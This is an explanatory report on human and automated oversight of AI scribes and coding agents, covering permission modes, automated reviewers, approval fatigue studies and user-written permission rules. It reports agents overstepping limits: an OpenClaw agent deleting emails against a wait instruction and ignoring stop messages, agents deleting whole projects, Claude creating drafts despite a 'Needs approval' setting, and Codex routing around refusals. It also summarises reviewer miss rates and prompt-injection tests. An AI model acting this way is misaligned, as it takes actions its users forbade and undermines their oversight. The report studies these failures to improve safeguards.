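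Errors that remain after signing matter more to patients than errors in drafts, but researchers have studied them much less. The Melbourne team could have counted them, because it had both the transcripts and the signed notes, but it studied only edits and time. If doctors missed two-thirds of the serious errors in the Davis drafts, as they missed two-thirds of the faulty replies in the simulation, about 35 in every 1,000 signed notes would still contain a serious error. This is a guess, because it combines results from two different tasks. A hospital could measure the actual rate by having independent reviewers compare a sample of signed notes with the recordings, if it has kept them.

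### Making approval more than a click

Software can improve checking by linking each sentence of the note to the part of the transcript that supports it. A doctor who doubts that she advised aspirin can click on the sentence and see what she said. This should help doctors catch invented information and statements credited to the wrong person. It does little to reveal omissions, because a missing sentence has no link to click, but the software could also list medically relevant parts of the conversation that the note leaves out. If the transcript is wrong, the doctor also needs the audio.

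Another design makes the doctor confirm each medicine and dose separately before she can sign. Taylor and colleagues give seven examples of serious errors, and four of them involve medicines: the aspirin advice, a wrong dose, a wrong instruction to continue metformin at its current dose, and the omission of a discussion that included a change of medication. Separate confirmation puts the doctor's effort where a mistake could do the most harm. But if the software showed ten unchanged medicines at every visit, she would soon confirm them all without reading. It would be better to show only medicines that are new, changed or different from the list in the record.

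Software can also highlight passages it rates as uncertain. This works only if the highlights match the errors. Doctors may read unhighlighted text less carefully, much as radiologists might with the "normal" tag in breast screening, so errors the software fails to highlight could become harder to catch. Highlighting also cannot mark a missing sentence. A hospital should therefore test whether highlighting helps doctors find more errors in the whole note, including the parts without highlights.

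In the most demanding design, the doctor records her own judgement before she sees the draft. For a patient's message, she could first choose whether the patient needs emergency care, an appointment or only advice. This step is meant to prevent errors like the two most dangerous ones in the simulation, where the reply sounded reasonable but missed an emergency. A doctor who had already chosen "emergency" would be unlikely to send advice about a stomach bug.

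Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this idea outside medicine in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They asked 199 people to reduce the carbohydrates in pictured meals by replacing an ingredient, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. They tested three designs, which they called "cognitive forcing functions". In one, people decided before they saw the advice. In another, they saw it only if they requested it, and in the third they had to wait for it. People using these designs relied on wrong advice less than people who saw the advice and an explanation straight away. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The benefit was also greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so the designs may be less useful to the people who most need them.

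*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays with AI help. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. The extra step did not lengthen the task, but they found the AI less useful. Deciding first may therefore reduce automation bias but make people more attached to their own first answer.

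For patient messages this trade-off may still be worthwhile, because the doctor's first answer concerns the patient's safety and the draft mostly saves typing. Making a doctor summarize every consultation before she sees the scribe's summary is harder to justify, since she would then have written the note herself. The experiments were on meals and animal X-rays, though, and doctors clearing an inbox at the end of the day may behave differently. The users' dislike also matters, because clinicians can usually ignore the drafts or leave the scribe off.

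### Whether careful checking uses up the time saved

The savings are often small enough for this to be a serious objection. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), to use the scribes DAX Copilot or Nabla, or their usual methods. Over two months, Nabla cut writing time per note by 9.5% compared with usual methods, while DAX made no significant difference. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that doctors with Nabla saved 41 seconds a note compared with their earlier average and those without a scribe saved 18 seconds, a net gain of 23 seconds.

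The average saving of 23 seconds per note already accounts for whatever checking the doctors did, but that checking may not have been enough. On average, the doctors reported that clinically significant inaccuracies appeared "occasionally", most often omissions and wrong pronouns. The trial recorded one mild safety event, but this is weak reassurance because an error is counted only if someone notices and reports it. Checking every note for another 23 seconds would cancel the average saving.

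Doctors used Nabla for only 29.5% of visits. If the average covers all their notes, and Nabla made no difference to the notes it didn't draft, it saved about 78 seconds on each note it drafted. That would leave doctors more time to check each draft.

A larger observational study also suggests a modest time saving. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a review, describes the study, in which Rotenstein and colleagues examined 8,581 clinicians at five US institutions, 1,809 of whom adopted AI scribes. Adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled work. For a doctor who sees 20 patients in that time, that saves 48 seconds per patient. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis, rates the evidence for a time saving as low-certainty, and its range of plausible effects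 includes an increase in time spent.

Much larger claims tend to come from simulations or models. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a simulation of primary-care visits, scribes cut documentation time by 69.1%. But total visit time, including reviewing and editing the note, was not significantly shorter.

The Melbourne team estimated that scribes saved 7.1 hours over 248 notes, or about 103 seconds a note. They compared the time to generate, read and edit the drafts with the time a typist of average speed would need to type the final notes. These times were calculated without timing the doctors. The team allowed 3.1 hours for reading, based on an ordinary adult reading speed. Checking a note against a memory or a transcript is slower than reading it, and the saving disappears if checking takes 3.3 times as long, or 2.6 times for a fast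 typist. The vendor, NexusMD.Ai, supplied the software and is listed among the authors' affiliations, which is another reason to want measured times.

Replies to patients leave even less time for checking drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 health professionals in New York, who used only 19.4% of drafts. The system wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no reply. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that using a draft saved about 20 seconds in a study at New York University. Even if staff saved that much on all 20 replies to 100 messages, they would lose the 400 seconds saved by spending five seconds on each of the 80 unneeded drafts. Drafting replies only to messages that need one would free that time for checking.

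Scribes can have benefits beyond saving time. In the UCLA trial, doctors with DAX reported a lower task load and less exhaustion even though they saved no significant time. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports on the Wisconsin trial, which took no money from the vendor. According to UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*, the trial randomly divided 66 clinicians into three waves. Work exhaustion fell, but professional fulfilment did not rise significantly. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* quotes a senior author of the five-institution study, who considers the time saved too small to explain all the reduction in burnout that earlier studies found. These survey results may be biased, because clinicians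 knew whether they had a scribe and may have hoped it would help.

A hospital can require some extra checking of AI drafts and still save doctors time, but probably not if they must compare every sentence with the recording. Suppose a doctor writes 20 notes a day and using AI drafts saves her 23 seconds on each, or nearly eight minutes in total. If half the notes contain a new or changed medicine, and confirming it takes 15 seconds, the checks take two and a half minutes and she still saves about five.

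## Coding agents that ask permission

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to edit files, run commands and fetch web pages to finish programming tasks. The model proposes each action, and ordinary software around it either carries the action out or holds it until the programmer approves. A programmer supervising an agent may have to approve dozens or hundreds of actions a day, whereas a doctor checks an AI scribe's draft once per visit. The agent usually works with the programmer's own access rights, so it can delete or publish almost anything she could.

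### From a proposed command to a decision

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a Manual mode in which the user approves most actions herself. When it proposes "npm test", a command that runs a project's tests, a prompt shows the command and a short description. The user can approve it once, approve it and stop further prompts about it, switch to automated review, or refuse. If she chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves a rule that allows commands beginning with "npm test" in this and later sessions in the same project. A similar approval for file edits lasts only until the session ends.

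Users and teams can also write their own rules. An allow rule lets an action run without a prompt, an ask rule always prompts, and a deny rule blocks the action. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match even if a later match is more specific. If a team denies every command for Amazon's cloud service but allows the one that lists stored files, Claude Code still blocks the listing command. Claude Code runs a chain of commands without a prompt only if every part is permitted, and it blocks the whole chain if any part matches a deny rule.

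These rules are enforced, unlike written instructions in a project's notes. But a rule for shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) matches the command's text, and the same operation can be written in several ways. Anthropic therefore warns that a deny rule is not a security boundary around a program.

A sandbox gives firmer protection because it uses the operating system to restrict which files and network addresses a command can reach, however the command is worded. By default, turning on Claude Code's sandbox also lets most commands inside it run without a prompt, even if the user has a general rule to ask about every command. A rule to ask about a particular command, such as one that uploads code, still produces a prompt.

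According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the company's coding agent, Codex, runs by default in a sandbox that has no network access and typically limits it to the current workspace. Under the "on-request" policy, Codex asks permission only when it needs to go beyond those limits. Under a stricter policy, it asks before running any command outside a trusted set, and under another it never asks. Users can also write standing rules that allow, prompt for or forbid commands outside the sandbox based on how the commands begin.

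Administrators can lock many of these settings. In Claude Code, they can block the reading of secret files, disable the mode that skips prompts, and make the program ignore all permission rules from users or projects. No user setting can override an administrator's deny rule. A user's own deny rules are slightly weaker. On a machine without managed settings or a company login, an add-on the user installs can approve an action those rules forbid. OpenAI also locks its own staff's settings. *Running Codex safely* describes a configuration that requires the sandbox, permits expected network destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

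### Modes that change who approves

If no rule decides the matter, Claude Code's permission mode does. The table summarises the modes in Anthropic's *Permission modes*.

| Mode | What can run without a prompt | What stops other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files and other read-only commands | The user |
| Accept edits | Also edits and common file commands inside the working folder | The user |
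| Plan | Exploration, but no edits to the source code | The user, who must approve a plan first |
| Auto | Actions that rules or an automated reviewer allow | The reviewer, or a prompt if an ask rule applies |
| Don't ask | Actions already permitted | The software, which refuses anything that would have prompted |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything | Deny rules and a few built-in checks |

A mode can permit more than its name suggests. "Accept edits" also approves commands that delete files in the working folder, which may include the only copy of work the user has not yet saved to the project's version history. Anthropic advises using the bypass mode only in an isolated environment, such as a container, where the agent cannot cause damage. Codex has a similar setting, full access, which removes both the sandbox and the prompts.

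### Approving a plan and approving an action

In plan mode, the agent studies the code and proposes a plan before it edits anything. The user can approve the plan and let the agent continue in auto mode, approve it but check each edit, or ask for changes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to approve a single action.

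The difference probably depends on what users are asked as well as how much attention they give it. A plan describes what the agent will build, and the user knows what she wants. A permission prompt may involve a command she doesn't understand. Users also routinely reject plans to improve them, so many of the rejections behind the 39% figure may have come from users who wanted a different design rather than users who saw a danger. The figure suggests that people read plans, but it doesn't show how often they would notice a harmful step.

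A plan also doesn't determine what the agent will do later. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to its actions. In Claude Code, approving a plan changes the permission mode but does not make the plan's steps binding. A user can also approve a plan by accident, because the key combination that normally switches modes accepts the plan when its approval prompt is open.

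Reviewing a coding agent's plan can catch a misunderstanding before the agent has done much work, but a later check is still needed to catch actions that depart from the plan.

### Handing approval to another model

Auto mode replaces most permission prompts with review by a second model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original design, in which reading files, searching them and editing files inside the project did not need review. The second model reviewed the remaining actions, including most shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. It received the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might have led it to approve something harmful.

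The reviewer makes a quick decision and reasons at length only about actions that the quick check flags. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. The quick check alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the unauthorised ones. Adding the slower check cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic accepted more misses to avoid about 810 false alarms per 10,000 ordinary actions, the same trade-off as in setting a threshold for breast screening. Because the test included only 52 unauthorised cases, the two-stage reviewer's true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

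In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user who says "Clean up the PR", for instance, has asked the agent to tidy a proposed code change but has not authorised it to overwrite the project's history.

If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to finish the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user to approve actions herself. While auto mode is on, it also suspends allow rules that would permit almost any program, because they would let dangerous commands skip the review.

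*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's equivalent for Codex. In an illustration covering 10,000 actions from internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. Codex found another way forward after four of the seven rejections and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Without the reviewer, the user would have seen 720 requests. The reviewer caught 90.3% of the unauthorised actions in a synthetic test, but it doesn't check actions that stay inside the sandbox, even harmful ones.

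Users have limited power to overrule these reviewers. In Codex, OpenAI passes the user's override to the reviewer as context, but the reviewer can still refuse if its policy forbids the action. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, individuals can write their own policy, but an organisation's requirements take precedence. Claude Code's reviewer is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation. The user has to leave auto mode or run the command herself to carry out those actions.

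### What people do with the prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic thinks many of them click reflexively. That may be right, but an approval rate is as ambiguous as an override rate, because nearly all the actions may have been safe. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it reviews, and fatigue cannot explain that rate.

As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created a standing rule allowing shell commands. Anthropic says that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules nearly as broad, such as permission to run any Python program. A rule that looks limited to one program can permit almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. If the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users, almost everyone with a rule had given up most of the protection of permission prompts,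 but if they are shares of users with a rule, about half had.

A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Some of these may have been safe because the user ran the agent in an isolated environment. Similarly, OpenAI found that a "sizable minority" of its own staff let Codex run every command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they make these decisions and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the permission questions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default (they could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

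The respondents did not treat all requests alike. The table gives some of their answers.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| More likely to approve read-only access | 98.1% |
| More likely to approve in a controlled or isolated environment | 82.2% |
| Look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges | 76.6% |
| Less likely to approve a request that does not fit the task | 67.3% |
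| Would never grant access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Would never grant full administrator rights | 56.1% |
| Would never let the agent delete files | 23.4% |

These distinctions are sensible and suggest that people try to save their attention for riskier requests. But they come from self-reports by volunteers, many recruited through professional contacts and social media. A person who intends to inspect every deletion may still miss one among fifty routine requests.

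Salerno and colleagues also warn against learning a user's preferences from her past approvals. She may have clicked "allow" because she was tired or had a deadline, so training a system on those clicks carries the same risk as training a filter on doctors' overrides.

### The planted-command study

To measure attention more directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing harmful ran if the tester approved it.

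Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not fall as sessions got longer.

The fall from 17% to 5% fits approval fatigue. In the four-day hospital study, by contrast, doctors who saw more drug alerts were not significantly more likely to override them. Fatigue may not explain the whole fall, because testers who click quickly could reach their fiftieth prompt sooner than careful ones. Unless the timing was random, the late group may have contained more people who were careless from the start. Fewer prompts might have kept the testers fresher, but even early on they approved five out of six dangerous commands.

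The testers would also have added little to the automated reviewer. Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers stopped six of those, or about 5%. Together they would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone.

There are good reasons to doubt that the 13.6% figure applies to ordinary work. Anthropic ran the study on its own product and was preparing to make auto mode the default. The testers had no code, customers or reputation at stake, and they knew they were in a test environment. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, most developers said they approve more readily in a controlled environment, so some testers may have clicked "yes" because they reasonably expected no damage. An engineer reviewing a command that would run on her company's live database might do much better.

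Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the study cannot show whether people become more careful after a near miss. The danger was deliberately obvious, whereas in real sessions it may look like reasonable problem-solving, which is harder for people and models to judge. The comparison includes only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones each side would have stopped. An outside team could settle much of this by repeating the test with developers working on their own projects, randomizing when the dangerous prompt appears, and also recording refusals of harmless commands.

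Anthropic's data from real use support the same conclusion, but they are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Severe means at least as bad as deleting data from a live database. Users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work. A model graded the harm, and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions.

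Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether hostile instructions hidden in outside content could make agents do harm. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's models in auto mode. But even without the reviewer, attacks on these models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so this part of the test provides little evidence about the reviewer's effect. The effect was clearer in Codex, where automated review reduced the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI released a newer version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

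### From an option to the default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced automated review as an optional preview. Claude Code then required approval by default for every file edit and shell command. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on individual and Team plans starting August 14, 2026. On October 22, it announced that most of its Claude apps would also use auto mode by default on several of those plans the next week.

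By late November, auto mode was the default mode for interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan. Anthropic lists several exceptions. Users who have already chosen another mode keep it unless they accept an invitation to switch. Organisations with Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law start in Manual mode, and administrators at other organisations can turn auto mode off. Runs started by scripts also begin in Manual mode. Nobody is there to answer a prompt, so the software refuses any action that needs approval unless the script's author has provided another way to grant it.

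For users who never open the settings, the change moves most approvals from a person to a model. Whether this makes them safer depends on how they handled prompts before. Users who skipped all prompts gain a check they didn't have. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for those who read every command carefully.

Mitchell and colleagues object that, over the longer term, people lose the skill and awareness needed for oversight as automation takes over more of the work. A developer in auto mode sees few requests, and some reach her only after the reviewer has blocked the agent several times. She then has to judge a difficult case without having followed the steps that led to it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses at important points and displays that help the user regain her understanding of the task.

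Their position paper does not test these remedies on coding agents, but its argument is compatible with Anthropic's results. The testers may have missed so many dangerous commands partly because it is hard to stay alert through a long run of nearly identical prompts.

### Permitted but not intended

A correctly set permission can still let an agent do something the user did not want. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Another found that an agent with full permission had created extra files and edited the project's introductory document. The agents had not necessarily broken any rule, because the rules specified where they could act but not which changes the task required.

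Refusals can be equally imprecise. One interviewee rejected several requests from Codex while fixing a fault. Codex then stopped asking and continued in another way, and he could not tell whether the new approach respected his refusals. A user who refuses access to a password file may be happy for the agent to test the program with invented data, or may want it to abandon anything that needs a password. Salerno and colleagues recommend separate ways to refuse one action and to rule out a whole approach.

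*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports about coding agents that had damaged or exposed files, or had flaws that could let them do so. In 76 reports the model pursued the wrong goal, and in 50 it went beyond the scope of the task. One user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all the project's code.

Human approval was a contributing factor in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, including some of the 80, the prompt did not give enough information for a good decision. For example, a prompt may show only the command that runs a setup script, so even a user who reads it carefully can't see what the script will change in their files.

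The reports help show how controls fail together. One user turned off delete protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The reports cannot show how often coding agents cause damage, because people rarely write public reports about sessions that go well. They also cannot show which product is safest, since a popular product will attract more reports.

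### When more questions make oversight less safe

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who becomes less reliable as requests accumulate. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of requests reaches the reviewer's capacity. Each further request lowers the catch rate by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. If capacity is 25, the catch rate is 60% at the 45th request and 20% from the 65th onward.

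Turan applied this model to 125 coding actions that a guard (an automated filter) had scored for risk. The guard lets actions below a threshold run and sends the others to the reviewer. A high threshold lets dangerous actions run without review, while a low one sends so many requests that the reviewer tires and approves dangerous ones. The table shows the result for three levels of capacity.

| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions sent for review at the safest setting | Dangerous actions that run at that setting | Dangerous actions that run if the guard asks about everything |
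|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every capacity, asking about all actions was less safe than asking about selected ones. Turan presents this as a modelling result, and it follows largely from the assumption that attention falls with each request. The exact shares are a poor guide to settings, because two-thirds of the 125 actions were dangerous or needed approval, and real sessions contain far more routine work.

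Anthropic's testers provide a rough check on the assumption. They were much less reliable at the start than Turan's reviewer, but their catch rate did fall, from 17% early on to 5% later. Suppose users catch 5% of the dangerous actions they are shown when a tool asks about everything, and 17% when it asks rarely. The selective tool would then stop more dangerous actions if it asked about at least 30% of them. A guard should be able to do that, but even if it flagged every dangerous action, the user would still approve 83% of them.

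Someone also has to decide which actions count as risky. Turan had a language model label 125 actions in the role of three reviewers, and the three sets of labels agreed only moderately. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 of the actions safe, while the "cautious" one called 45 safe. Real developers may disagree more or less, but a fixed list of risky actions is unlikely to suit every team.

### Keeping a person at the irreversible steps

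Many actions do not need advance approval because the user can reverse them if they turn out to be mistakes. In the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell what happened to the files, the damage was easy to repair in 31%, took substantial effort to repair in 29%, and was at least partly permanent in 40%. These figures come from reports of harm, so they probably overstate how often ordinary mistakes are permanent, but they show why it is useful to separate reversible actions from irreversible ones.

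To make more actions reversible, Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them. After each command, it shows the agent which files changed, so the agent can undo a mistake and try again. Agents detected and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In the other three, the changes were still on hold, so the user could reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as without it and needed fewer decisions from the user.

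This moves the user's review to the end of the task, when she can see what the agent changed. She may still not read a long list of changes, and a later review cannot undo the agent reading a password or sending it elsewhere. YoloFS therefore asks her permission before the agent opens sensitive files, whatever command the agent uses.

A large enough irreversible loss can justify adding a human check to automated review, although the testers' poor performance is the strongest argument against doing so. The testers stopped six dangerous commands that auto mode missed, out of 1,053. By the approval condition in the first section, a second check with that success rate is worthwhile only if the expected loss of working time before either check is more than about 175 times the time it takes to ask. If a prompt takes ten seconds, the threshold is about half an hour of work. A 1% chance of destroying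 more than 50 hours of work would meet it, but a routine edit that takes a minute to reverse would fall far short.

The estimate is rough because it rests on only six commands and ignores the fatigue that each prompt adds. The files' owners might also do better than the testers, especially if they saw one request a day instead of fifty. Still, the calculation shows how human approval can be a poor general safeguard but worthwhile for a few actions, such as deleting data without a backup, changing a live system or publishing private code.

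Claude Code users can already reserve some approvals for themselves. An ask rule still prompts the user in auto mode, so a team can let the automated reviewer handle routine commands and require its own approval for, say, releasing software to customers. Anthropic also recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The team has to keep its list of ask rules short to limit approval fatigue.

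The prompt should also look different from a routine request. It could show which files or system the action would affect, whether a backup exists and how to reverse the action, as Salerno and colleagues recommend. When the software cannot determine the effect of a command, it could run the command on a copy first and show the user the result. If it cannot make a copy, the prompt should state plainly that the effect is unknown, because a developer who sees only a script's name may assume someone has already checked the script.

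## Standing rules written by ordinary users

In February 2026, the AI agent OpenClaw trashed or archived hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, a director of safety research at Meta, although she had told it to wait for her approval. OpenClaw is an open-source program that runs on the user's own computer. According to Krebs on Security (2026), it is most useful when it has complete access to the user's digital life, including their inbox and calendar. Agents like this can reach messages, money and private records, but most people who might use them cannot write a permission rule in code.

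Yue had asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes the rest of her request: "don't action until I tell you to." This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. On her real inbox, the agent began deleting without asking and kept going when she told it from her phone to stop. She had to run to the computer and shut down the agent's processes. Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that she later called it a "rookie mistake".

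### Why the instruction did not hold

A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window. When a long session fills the window, the agent's software replaces older text with a shorter summary, a step called compaction. Yue believes that her inbox was large enough to trigger compaction and that the summary left out her instruction. If so, the test inbox could not have revealed the problem, because it was too small to fill the window.

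Her explanation is plausible, but it is the only one available, and she was not sure of it. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, and she wondered whether she had missed one. When she later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This reply is weak evidence against compaction because her question repeated the instruction, so the model could have agreed whether or not the summary had kept it.

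Whatever the cause, only the model's compliance with Yue's instruction protected the emails. Verkkouutiset's *Metan johtaja liitti tekoälyagentin sähköpostiinsa*, a Finnish news report, notes that OpenClaw did not require human approval for its actions. The instruction was text that the model could lose, misread or give too little weight. An enforced limit would not have depended on what the model remembered. Yue could have given the agent access that let it read emails but not delete them, or put a program between the agent and the mailbox to hold every deletion until she approved it.

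After the incident, the agent wrote her requirement into a memory file and called it a "hard rule". Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that the contents of this file survive compaction. The agent is therefore less likely to lose the rule, but it is still an instruction that the model can fail to follow.

Yue may have had an enforced control without knowing it. Commenters told her that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop", but she had typed longer messages, such as "stop" followed by the agent's name, which the program may have passed to the model as ordinary text. An emergency control like this is of little use unless users know the exact word it requires.

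### From a wish to a restriction

Software can enforce a user's wish only if she turns it into something the software can apply. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed systems that let users set their own permissions. It divides the process into three steps: the user states a rule, the system translates it into an internal policy, and something enforces the policy. The table shows the main ways to carry out each step, using the invented example of a user who wants her agent to "never send my bank details".

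| Step | Route | What happens to the bank rule | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating | Her own words | She types the sentence | "Bank details" could mean her account number or every transaction |
| Stating | Fixed choices | She picks "never" for an action on a menu | The nearest item may be "send email", which blocks far too much |
| Stating | Privacy labels | She labels her bank data private, so it cannot go to public destinations | An old email contains the number but has no label |
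| Stating | A structured rule or program | She blocks outgoing emails that contain the number | The agent enters the number in a web form |
| Stating | Nothing | The system guesses her wishes from each request | Nobody has told it about the bank details |
| Translating | Direct use or fixed conversion | The policy matches what she entered | It keeps any gap she left |
| Translating | A language model | The model turns her sentence into a formal rule | The rule covers emails but not web forms |
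| Enforcing | The agent's cooperation | The agent tries to comply | It forgets, as Yue's agent may have done |
| Enforcing | A second model | The model judges each outgoing message | A misleading message persuades it |
| Enforcing | Code that a model writes | The code checks each message | The model makes a mistake in the code |
| Enforcing | The tool's provider | The email service applies its own check | Each service may check differently |
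| Enforcing | Ordinary code | The software blocks every message that matches the rule | The agent writes the number in words |
| Enforcing | The user | She approves or refuses each message | She overlooks the number |

The bank details can leak if any step fails, so strong enforcement cannot make up for a bad translation. Rules that are easy to write also tend to be harder to apply reliably. Almost anyone can type a sentence, but a language model usually has to interpret it, either when translating the rule or when enforcing it. Ordinary code applies a precise rule reliably, but few people could write one that covers emails, web forms and attachments.

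The proposed systems reflect this conflict. Michael and Roesner found that 12 of the 21 reduced the work of specifying rules, 11 based their rules on formal methods, and 12 enforced them without relying on a language model to decide, but none did all three. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. A user who wrote the bank rule and then needed to send her account number to a new employer might have no way to lift it.

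### Settings that did less than they promised

Michael and Roesner also tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in late May and early June 2026. Four offered a fixed set of permission settings, and the fifth offered none. By their classification, no agent had a setting for a rule as specific as "never send my bank details". The user could only block a whole kind of action, approve each case herself, or write the rule as an instruction in the conversation.

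The most troubling result involved the Claude chatbot, which let users choose "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each kind of action. Even when "Needs approval" was selected for creating email drafts, Claude sometimes created one without asking, and its log recorded that no approval was required. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced the result at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on July 2. The only way to prevent unapproved drafts was to remove Claude's access to the tool.

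An unsent draft does little harm, and the researchers had asked for one. But a user who chooses "Needs approval" expects to be asked, and here a model seems to have decided whether asking was necessary. Claude's explanation of its own behaviour is not reliable evidence of why this happened, but the log shows that no approval step took place.

Permissions could also remain after the user no longer wanted them. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, asked for access to folders, but the researchers found no way to withdraw that access within the app. A new session started without the old permissions, but reopening an earlier session restored them. To remove them permanently, the user had to use the operating system or uninstall the app.

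ChatGPT's permission controls had a different gap. In chat mode, it needed approval for every action that a permission covered, and the user could not grant approval in advance. In agent mode, it controlled a remote browser and could open Gmail there with no permission setting, so a restriction on mailbox access in chat mode did not apply.

These products change quickly, and the researchers could see only the products' menus, behaviour and some logs. Their findings are good evidence that in early summer 2026 the settings did not always work as a user would expect, but they do not show how often this happened or whether the companies have since fixed the problems.

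### Testing rules on people outside software

Even a perfectly enforced rule helps only if the user chooses one that settles whether an action is allowed. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, an online experiment with 113 US adults who did not work in software. Each participant supervised the same simulated agent through a day of email, travel and trip planning. The agent proposed 18 actions. The user's requests called for 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, and the other seven went beyond the requests, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a lounge pass.

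Yan compared three designs. In the first, participants approved or refused every action. In the second, a language model let eight actions run and passed the other ten, including all seven excess ones, to the participant. The model could not block any action itself. In the third, participants wrote four standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions, such as looking up the travel time, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

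| Result | Approving every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Excess actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% (97 of 245) |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average total time | 142.1 seconds | 120.0 seconds | 128.8 seconds |

After adjustment, people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less excess activity than those who approved every action (confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1 points). The gap with automated review was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups allowed nearly all the requested actions.

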